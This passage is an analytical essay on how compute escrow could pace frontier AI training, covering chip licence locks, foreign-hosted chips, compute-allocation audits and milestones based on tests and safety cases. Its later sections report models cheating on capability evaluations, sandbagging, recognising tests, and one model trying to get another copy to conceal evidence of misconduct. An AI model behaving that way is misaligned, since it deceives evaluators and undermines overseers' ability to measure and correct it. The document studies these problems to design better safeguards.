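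By 17 November there were no reports that either company had given notice, according to Infobae, but neither can do so before January. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, circulated on X, said the agreements would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

### Chips that stop without a licence

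A lock inside the chip would work no matter who owned the data centre. In a simple hypothetical design, each chip has a counter and a permanent identity. The holder issues a licence, a short digital file that specifies the chip, how much computation it allows and when it expires. The chip checks the holder's digital signature, adds the allowance to its counter and subtracts from it as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or becomes too slow for training. After the next gate, the holder signs a new licence for every chip in the cluster.

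In the example, the tranche released on day 25 would allow each chip 1,200 hours of work, or about 4.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Each licence would need a serial number so that the developer could not load it twice, and the counter would have to keep its count through a power cut. The holder should allow a small surplus, because some chips will break down and other chips cannot use their remaining allowance.

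A plain counter cannot distinguish an hour of training from an hour of serving customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could make this distinction. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work, and the guarantee processors on many chips could combine their statements. A developer could then prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure.

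The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a valid licence only for computations above a certain size, so that smaller jobs could continue after a failed gate. It might even require tests at intervals during training and stop the run if the model exceeded a capability threshold, which would build the gate into the hardware. But Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make such tests reliable for a model trained to underperform.

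Whoever sets the rules can release the compute, and in the proposal this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together. A developer that controlled the rules could unlock its own chips, so an escrow could require signatures from both the holder and the verifier.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless it received a software update at regular intervals, for example every three months. That is too long for a run with gates on days 25 and 75, but the interval is adjustable. The feature also creates a serious risk of wrongful cut-off, because if the holder went bankrupt or sent out a faulty update, every chip it controlled could stop, including those serving customers. A new licence or a corrected update would usually restart them. Breaking into the enclosure has more lasting effects, since the device erases its secret keys and,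 in one option, destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also consider a list of workloads that would always be allowed.

In April 2025 this existed only as a design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules could be. The closest existing technology was confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts a customer's data and can confirm some facts about how it is being processed. On AI chips, it did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. Confidential computing also does not, by itself, stop a chip when an allowance runs out.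 Parties signing an escrow in late 2026 would need to test the chips in their cluster for each function the agreement relied on.

At first, only new chips would have the lock. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, half of all compute would be locked after one year and three quarters after two, assuming no old chips were retired. The unlocked quarter would still equal all the compute that existed on the starting date. A developer that gathered enough of those older chips could train a model as large as any that was possible on that date.

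### Chips kept in another country

Patell and Guest's idea of keeping chips in a foreign jurisdiction needs no special hardware. The owner sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets the results back. Training a model this way is practical because the heaviest data traffic runs between chips in the same building. The host controls the guards and the power supply, so it can stop the chips or seize them.

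A neutral country could turn this kind of bond into an escrow for a training run by hosting the developer's cluster and supplying power for 25 days, then for another 50 once the developer passed the first gate, and so on. The host would be the escrow holder and would need a verifier that both sides trusted.

A wrongful cut-off could be permanent, because a company can sue a cloud provider but may have no effective court to turn to if a government keeps its chips. The host would also gain valuable hardware by making a false accusation. If the chips needed a licence from their owner as well, the host could switch them off but not use them, which would remove much of the incentive to accuse the owner falsely. The half-trained model's weights would need protection too, because they would be in the host's territory. The devices that Petrie and colleagues propose could encrypt the weights so that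 only approved chips could read them.

The deposit would also lose value as the chips aged. If chips worth $1 billion lost 30 percent of their value each year, they would be worth $490 million after two years, and the owner would have about half as much to lose by breaking its promise.

This method could cover only the chips that their owners agreed to send abroad and that export rules allowed to leave. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the countries over which it has little control are often the ones those restrictions target. The share sent abroad would also have to be large. If a developer kept 70 percent of its chips at home, it could go on training with them even if the host seized the other 30 percent as punishment.

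## Milestones based on how compute is used

Conditions about compute are the easiest to check of those an escrow could set for a tranche, because a developer's logs and its suppliers' bills both record chip-hours. A verifier can compare the two without deciding whether a model is dangerous. However, chip-hours measure only the input to development, and two runs of the same size can produce models with quite different abilities.

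A compute milestone could limit the total operations in a training run, require a minimum share of compute to go to safety research, or forbid unreported training.

In the $1 billion example, the developer should have used 60 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, by the gate on day 75. If the verifier finds more, the next tranche stays locked. But the parties have to agree on what counts as part of the run. Suppose another model used 10 million chip-hours to write some of the training text. The developer would then pass only if those hours didn't count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for closing them. One aim of the principles is to avoid discouraging responsible risk mitigation. A limit that included safety tests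 could discourage them, since the developer could make room for more training by testing less.

A developer might also split a large job into pieces that each look small. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably catch this.

A minimum share of compute for safety research and a ban on unreported training both apply to the whole company, so the verifier also has to monitor chips that the escrow does not lock. Otherwise a developer can break either rule on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs this broader monitoring, unless the plan turns the chips off.

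### From workload logs to a published allocation

Dean and Larsen (2026) give the most detailed plan for such an audit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Like Lifland, they write for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. They designed the audit for companies that want to prove they are slowing down, but it would suit an escrow with few changes.

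The company starts by logging every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the entry also identifies the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer work, it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text was later used for training. The company also keeps the conversation unless it has promised the customer not to, in which case an auditor has to rely on the rest of the entry.

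The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as the output of an Nvidia H100. Suppose safety researchers use 25 million hours on H100s while everyone else uses 75 million hours on newer chips that are twice as fast. Safety research then gets 25 percent of the chip-hours but only 25 ÷ (25 + 150), or 14 percent, of the compute. Without the conversion, a company could meet a safety target by giving its safety team its oldest chips.

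Next, staff and AI systems sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its outside auditor could not resolve. In an escrow, the verifier would do the auditor's job of verifying each disclosure. On that schedule, three full disclosures would fit between the gates on days 25 and 75.

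Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with an invented company. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) also show how the company might look after moving compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% | 11% |
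| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent in the last column follows from their total of 20 percent for capabilities, which includes customer work that feeds back into training. Neither version of this company would meet a 25 percent safety milestone. After the change, "other research" reaches only 11 percent, or 22 percent with the misuse checks included. The escrow contract would have to specify whether those checks count as safety research, because companies already need them to run their service.

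### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic audit would withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a trial result, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

Their one-line summary of the estimate gives no base for the percentage, which matters for an escrow. Suppose a milestone requires 25 percent of all the developer's compute to go to safety research. If the error is 6 percent of the developer's total compute, a reported 25 percent could mean 19 to 31 percent. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, the range is only 23.5 to 26.5 percent.

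Suppose the company uses 100 million chip-hours between two gates. On the wider reading, it could fall 6 million chip-hours short of the target and still pass. At $5 each, those hours are worth $30 million and would run the example training for seven and a half days. On the narrower reading, it could divert 1.5 million chip-hours, enough for less than two days of training.

Unless the parties can establish the base, they should probably plan for the wider range. They could require a reported share of 31 percent, so that at least 25 percent went to safety even with the largest error. But a developer that accurately reported spending 28 percent would then fail the milestone and be delayed, although it had spent more than the required 25 percent.

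The problem is worse when the required share is small. If the contract required 5 percent, a company that did no safety research could report 5 percent and remain within a 6-point error. A small minimum share would therefore need a much more accurate audit than a large one.

### Telling safety work from capability work

Even with a perfect log, the verifier still has to decide which jobs count as safety research. Suppose a team trains a model to notice its own programming mistakes. The model becomes safer to leave unsupervised, but it also becomes a better programmer, which is what customers pay for. The developer could honestly describe the project as safety research or as product development, and knows much more about the work than the verifier does.

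Dean and Larsen put any work that improves capabilities into the capability category, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as the company cannot get large capability gains from work outside the category. That seems like the right aim, but the verifier still has to find out whether the company can get such gains.

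The company would have to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability side, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute on that side were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would miss all of it only about 4 percent of the time. If 2 percent were mislabelled, the sample would miss all of it about 55 percent of the time. Both figures assume that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is the main difficulty.

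Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety during one week in July 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out the method and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic considers the estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter. It would also count projects that were mainly about safety as capability work if they improved capabilities a little, so the safety share for that week would presumably be below 6 percent.

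Reports of a second figure show how easily the base of a percentage gets lost. The Indian Express and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report that safety work used about 12 percent of the compute for research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that research done by AI used 12 percent of all research compute, which doesn't measure safety work.

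The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, not total compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers received at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If all the rest went to research, safety's share of the total would be roughly 4 percent. Other well-known targets use different bases. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge counted only the compute the company had already secured, and Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For a company that spends 70 percent of its compute on research, a quarter of research compute is 17.5 percent of the total.

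A minimum share can also distort the research. Business Today reports that Anthropic called compute an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some of the work depends more on people than on chips. A safety team that had to use up 25 percent of a company's compute would have a reason to prefer large experiments to careful ones. It might even repeat an experiment on a bigger model just to reach the required share.

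### Making the safety work public

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests making the safety work public, which would avoid most of this argument. The US government would require each leading developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least another 25 percent for transparent safety research or outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. A funder could write similar shares into an escrow agreement.

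By default, the developer would publish the results and code of everything it ran on the safety share. If it used that share to improve its models' capabilities, it would pay for all the compute while its rivals got the benefit free. The developer would therefore have little reason to mislabel capabilities work as safety work, and the verifier could mainly check that the work had been published.

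The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if developers spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the share towards 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce more safety progress than capability progress. It would need to watch this closely, because the group assumes in its modelling that the 25 percent would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly. That would effectively double the 5 percent that the rules leave for capabilities.

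The group acknowledges that if everything had to be public, a developer might keep its best code and methods out of safety experiments, making the results less informative about the models it was actually building. The proposal therefore allows exceptions agreed in advance, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask an auditor to approve other redactions. The auditor would see the complete records, with instructions to make sure any capability progress was published.

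Each exception to the publication requirement brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. Developers would probably need several exceptions, because some safety work is dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The deterrent also depends on whether rivals can use the results. A developer with far more chips than anyone else might still gain the most from a published method, and it could use the method privately until the paper came out. Publication also helps developers outside the escrow, including those with no safety conditions. The AI Futures Project would limit the requirement to safety research partly because it does not want the United States alone to publish all its AI research.

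Researchers cannot properly write up an experiment that ended two days before an escrow gate, so the milestone could be limited to work that finished at least 30 days earlier. The gate on day 75 would then cover work finished by day 45. The record should include failed experiments too, because if a developer published only its successes, the verifier might be unable to account for much of the compute.

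The AI Futures Project also considers a version without publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would adjust the minimum share accordingly. This protects trade secrets better, but the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the auditors' estimate if $400 million depended on it.

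### Mislabelled work and hidden compute

Lifland says the auditor has to check that the compute it can see matches the company's claims, and that there is no other compute. Publishing the safety work helps with the first check but doesn't reveal chips that are missing from the log.

The AI Futures Project worries that another company could generate training data on its own chips and sell the filtered results to the developer. It proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of their customers' use. To enforce these rules, a verifier would have to examine purchases and data sources as well as chips.

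Dean and Larsen consider using outside compute and mislabelling capability work among the most worrying problems, partly because neither requires anyone to lie outright. Staff who know a tranche depends on a 25 percent share may resolve each doubtful case in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen recommend that every disclosure state that the company is doing neither. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later in financial reports or another document that carries serious legal liability. Executives could still deceive the auditor, and employees could deceive the executives, but Dean and Larsen expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully before signing.

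In an escrow, a developer that made a false disclosure could also lose its remaining tranches. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties are harsh enough, but it would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

The verifier could also compare the logs with outside records, such as suppliers' bills. If suppliers billed 100 million chip-hours and the logs contained 94 million, the contract could count the missing 6 million as capability research until the developer explained them. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, because it receives no bills for chip-hours. In that case, the verifier would need an inventory of chips and perhaps electricity records.

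### Technical proof of what the chips did

People can falsify logs and bills, so researchers have looked for evidence that comes from the computation itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an influential early design. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in its memory, so that an inspector could retrieve it later. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights.

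An inspector would then take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each weight snapshot to a training transcript. Together they would check whether following that transcript would have produced those weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of unreported training. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could keep a secret stock out of the sample.

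An inspector would need to check only a small share of the chips. If a developer in the example used 330 of its 33,000 chips for a hidden run, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The inspector could determine from the transcripts the total compute in a run, some properties of the training data and how much of the training used reinforcement learning. That would be enough to verify a limit on operations and a ban on unreported training, but not whether a project was safety research, because that depends on the purpose of the work.

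Shavit offered this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. In 2023, hundreds of thousands of chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and some could not be upgraded or even found. Purely cryptographic proofs, which would not need trusted chips, were far too slow for the largest training runs. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed guarantee processors that would produce similar signed evidence on the chip, but these were also only a design.

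Some recent work focuses on verifying inference, the running of a finished model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that such checks could show that chips were running only permitted models, which would support a complete pause in training. Checking that training stays within a limit is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. Escrow needs this second kind of check because it releases budgets for training runs.

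According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a November 2026 prototype by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 17 seconds, but producing it takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as generating the reply normally.

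A verifier could pick one reply in a thousand at random, after the developer had sent them all, and require proofs for only those. This would add about 7 percent to the cost of serving customers. The verifier could use the proofs to confirm that customers were using the same model that passed a safety test. But FlashProve does not cover training, and it cannot show what the developer's other chips are doing. Anthropic also does not promise that the published protocol, formal proofs and working code match exactly.

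*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools for enforcing a treaty are not ready to deploy. David describes himself as a non-expert who relied heavily on AI for his research, so his conclusion is weak evidence on its own, though it fits the state of the prototypes. A treaty also has to withstand governments, which can tamper with their own data centres or interfere with the chip supply, while an escrow has to withstand a company. The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules, possibly reinforced by software proofs. A private contract would have auditors but no government enforcement, so it would have to rely on the threat of losing the remaining tranches.

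## Milestones based on model tests and safety cases

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so to tie a tranche to risk, the parties need a milestone about the model itself or the safeguards around it.

A usable milestone has five properties. The parties set it before the money goes into escrow. An outsider can measure it, and a second outsider who repeats the measurement gets a similar result. The developer cannot easily meet it without achieving the safety it is meant to indicate. The result arrives before the developer spends the next tranche.

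In the $1 billion example, several kinds of evidence could decide the gate on day 150. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems, that the model completes. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a protected network, and the developer passes if the model cannot. In a safeguard test, specialists try to get past the protections, for example by tricking the model into giving dangerous help. An independent audit examines the developer's records, staff and practices. A safety case can draw on all of these. Here is a rough comparison:

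| Evidence | Fixed in advance? | Measurable by an outsider? | Repeatable? | Hard to satisfy without real safety? | Ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | Mostly | No, it measures ability | Yes, in hours or days |
| Dangerous-capability test | Mostly | Yes, with a version that does not refuse | Depends on tools and prompts | Only if the model does its best | Usually, in days or weeks |
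| Safeguard test | The effort, but not the attacks | Yes | Poorly, because attackers learn | Fairly, against the attacks tried | Usually, in weeks |
| Independent audit | The scope and the questions | Only from inside the company | Partly | Fairly, if the records are complete | Only if the auditor is already there |
| Safety case | The questions, but not the answers | Only with very wide access | Poorly, because reviewers differ | Depends on the reviewers | Only if work starts early |

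Even a benchmark score varies with the sample of tasks. If a model can complete 80 percent of tasks of a certain kind, its score on a random 200 of them will usually fall between about 74 and 86 percent. With a pass mark of 80, it would have roughly even odds of passing. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, the verifier can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 1 percent. At a rate just under 1 percent, a model that handled a million requests a day could misbehave nearly 10,000 times a day.

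An escrow could pair a dangerous-capability test with a safeguard test. It could release the tranche if the model stayed below a capability threshold, or if the model crossed the threshold and its safeguards passed their own test. A developer would then have less to gain from hiding a dangerous ability, because admitting it would not necessarily stop the run. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already ties safeguards to two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies with a similar structure, under which a developer halts if its safeguards cannot manage the risk.

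### How the scoring rule can decide the verdict

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test used more than 100 programming tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

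METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. The estimate was 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If an escrow contract released a tranche only for a time horizon below 24 hours, the model would pass if the verifier used METR's normal scoring and fail if it used either alternative.

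The contract has to specify the burden of proof as well as the scoring rule, because the estimates are too uncertain for the scoring rule alone to determine whether a model passes. The 95 percent interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours. If the developer had to show with 95 percent confidence that the horizon was below 24 hours, it would fail under all three scoring rules. If the verifier instead had to show that the horizon was above 24 hours, the model would pass even with the cheating discarded, because the interval for that estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

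METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have been outside the test's reliable range from the start.

How to count cheating depends on the milestone's purpose. A funder that pays for performance should count it as failure, because the model did not do the work. But if cheating also counted as failure under a limit on dangerous ability, a model could stay below the limit by cheating on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success is more cautious in that case, but a bug in the test could then delay a developer. The verifier could fix the bugs and rerun the tasks if the schedule allowed. It would also have to keep the instructions the same, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat.

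METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may be sound, but a developer refused $400 million because of it would object that the contract specified a number. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. An escrow contract would have to remove that right, at least for the certificate.

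A measure with a single formula, such as perplexity, can also depend on choices outside the contract. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive and president published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes common safety standards for the industry. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond an agreed threshold. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity and other tests, and the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

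Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but perplexities aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2<sup>−600</sup>, so they predict it equally well. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their perplexities are 2<sup>600/200</sup>, or 8, and 2<sup>600/300</sup>, or 4. Developers could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, if they all used the same text and nobody had trained on it.

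OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company published its models' results but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A verifier would need its own private text and direct access to the model's predictions. InfoCom also reports that the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced. An escrow is one way to enforce such a threshold, but it would not improve the measurement.

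### Faulty tests and training to the test

Clear scoring rules do not help if the benchmark is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a program marks each answer by running tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that the benchmark had flawed tests and that material from it had leaked into training data. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

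Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. Suppose a contract limited programming ability by requiring a score below 85 percent. A model that solved every problem could still pass with a score of 84 percent if the faulty tests rejected its answers to all 82, while a weaker model that had memorised the expected answers could score higher and fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but questioned that benchmark too in an audit it published later in 2026.

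OpenAI's own models are scored on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. A developer that had just missed an escrow milestone would have a much stronger reason to find fault with the test. The parties could pay for an independent audit of the questions before day 0 and let the expert panel, rather than the developer, remove bad questions later.

A milestone fixed on day 0 also gives the developer 150 days to train for it. The developer can train on thousands of similar questions without copying the ones on the test. This matters less if the skill carries over to other work, but safety training often has to hold up against people trying to defeat it. A developer could train a model to refuse 1,000 known trick requests, and the model could score perfectly on a test made from them but still comply when a request is reworded.

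A private test is the usual remedy. AI Futures Project would include some private benchmarks in any official measure of capability, to make it harder to game. In an escrow, the contract could fix the subject, difficulty and pass mark, while the verifier kept the questions secret and drew a new sample for each gate. But if the model ran on the developer's computers, the questions would pass through the developer's systems, and the verifier could not safely reuse them. Secrecy also means fewer people can check the questions for mistakes. The panel would need to see the questions during an appeal, since a developer cannot show that a hidden test is faulty.

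A sound private test can still miss an important failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for long tasks that, when a small number of staff began using it, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited use. A verifier that could apply only the tests listed on day 0 would have had to pass this model. The contract should therefore let the verifier withhold a tranche over a serious failure that nobody foresaw, although this makes the condition less predictable for the developer.

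### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A developer passes a dangerous-capability test when its model does badly, which creates a reason to sandbag. The developer might give the model poor instructions, too little time or no tools. It could also train the model to fail at dangerous tasks unless the request contained a secret phrase. A model could underperform without anyone at the company intending it, if training had taught it that strong results led to restrictions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework update listed sandbagging among the risks for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests.

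Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of behavior, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in situations where the models could act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information that a user needed. The researchers then trained versions of both models to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

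However, the models' written reasoning showed that they often suspected they were being tested. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning. The models acted covertly less often when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test, and more often when it described the situation as real. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test. In one training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

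Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 20.6 percent of the test cases, the verifier measures a rate of 7.9 percent, which is too low but still alarming. If it suspects 80 percent of them, the measured rate is 2 percent, and the model could pass a milestone set at that level without being any safer. It is also hard to know how often a model suspects a test, because it can recognise one without writing that it has.

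Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. Neither finding includes a percentage comparable to the 2025 figures.

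A contract that releases money whenever the number of detected incidents falls could reward concealment. The incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such overt behavior, but it might be more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

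The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track evaluation awareness, or whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds for it that block progress. An escrow could, for example, disregard any behavioral test in which the model mentioned being tested in more than 5 percent of cases. But the easiest way to meet that condition would be to train the model not to mention being tested. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this danger by hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not reward reasoning that merely looks acceptable. The verifier would have to check that the developer had followed this rule.

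Independent fine-tuning is a more direct check for hidden abilities. The verifier briefly trains a copy of the model on the kind of task the model failed. If the copy improves very quickly, the model probably had the ability already. AI Futures Project thinks this would probably expose sandbagging on AI research tasks, especially if automated auditors also reviewed the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

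Some experimental evidence supports fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless a prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover those abilities without the password. But the researchers had built these models for the experiment and knew which abilities were hidden. For a new and dangerous ability, a verifier might have no good demonstrations to use. The verifier might also teach the model something new, and the developer could then argue that this caused the model to fail the test. The contract could avoid that argument by applying its limit to the model after a stated amount of fine-tuning. This is also a sensible measure of risk if thieves or customers could fine-tune the model themselves.

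Reviewing training records can show whether the developer rewarded poor performance, but only if the records are complete. The review is less useful if the model learned to underperform as a side effect, since that aim would not appear in any file. Petrie and colleagues think their proposed guarantee processors could plausibly verify that nobody had trained a model to underperform, but that doing this without exposing private information would be very difficult. That difficulty would matter less in an escrow with an embedded verifier, who would already have access to the company's systems.

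### Safety cases as release conditions

No single test covers what the model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards would contain it. A safety case is meant to combine evidence on all three. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well. An escrow needs this broader use because its milestones come before the model is finished.

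On day 150, the developer's main claim might be that another 100 days of training inside a particular data centre would not cause a catastrophe. The developer could support this with separate claims that the model cannot escape its test environment, that staff would notice an attempt in time and that they could stop the run. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. The case also has to cover the rest of the training period, because the model on day 250 will be more capable than the one the verifier can test.

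OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes something close to this kind of gate. It argues that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that a safety case for AI is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

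According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause all the affected training at once.

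An escrow could use most of this procedure and add a veto for the outside verifier. OpenAI's guidelines leave the vetoes with its own managers, who also want the model finished. The plan for an immediate pause would be harder to copy. If a safety case accepted on day 75 was found to be wrong on day 90, the developer would already have the $300 million it needed to reach day 150. The escrow holder could respond only if it controlled chip-hours and released them in small amounts, or if the contract let it demand unspent money back.

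The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and use reinforcement learning later. If pre-training took the first 150 days of the example run, OpenAI's rule would not apply to the gates on days 25 and 75. A partly pre-trained model is hard to test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or work through long tasks, so those early gates would have to depend more on the developer's security and plans.

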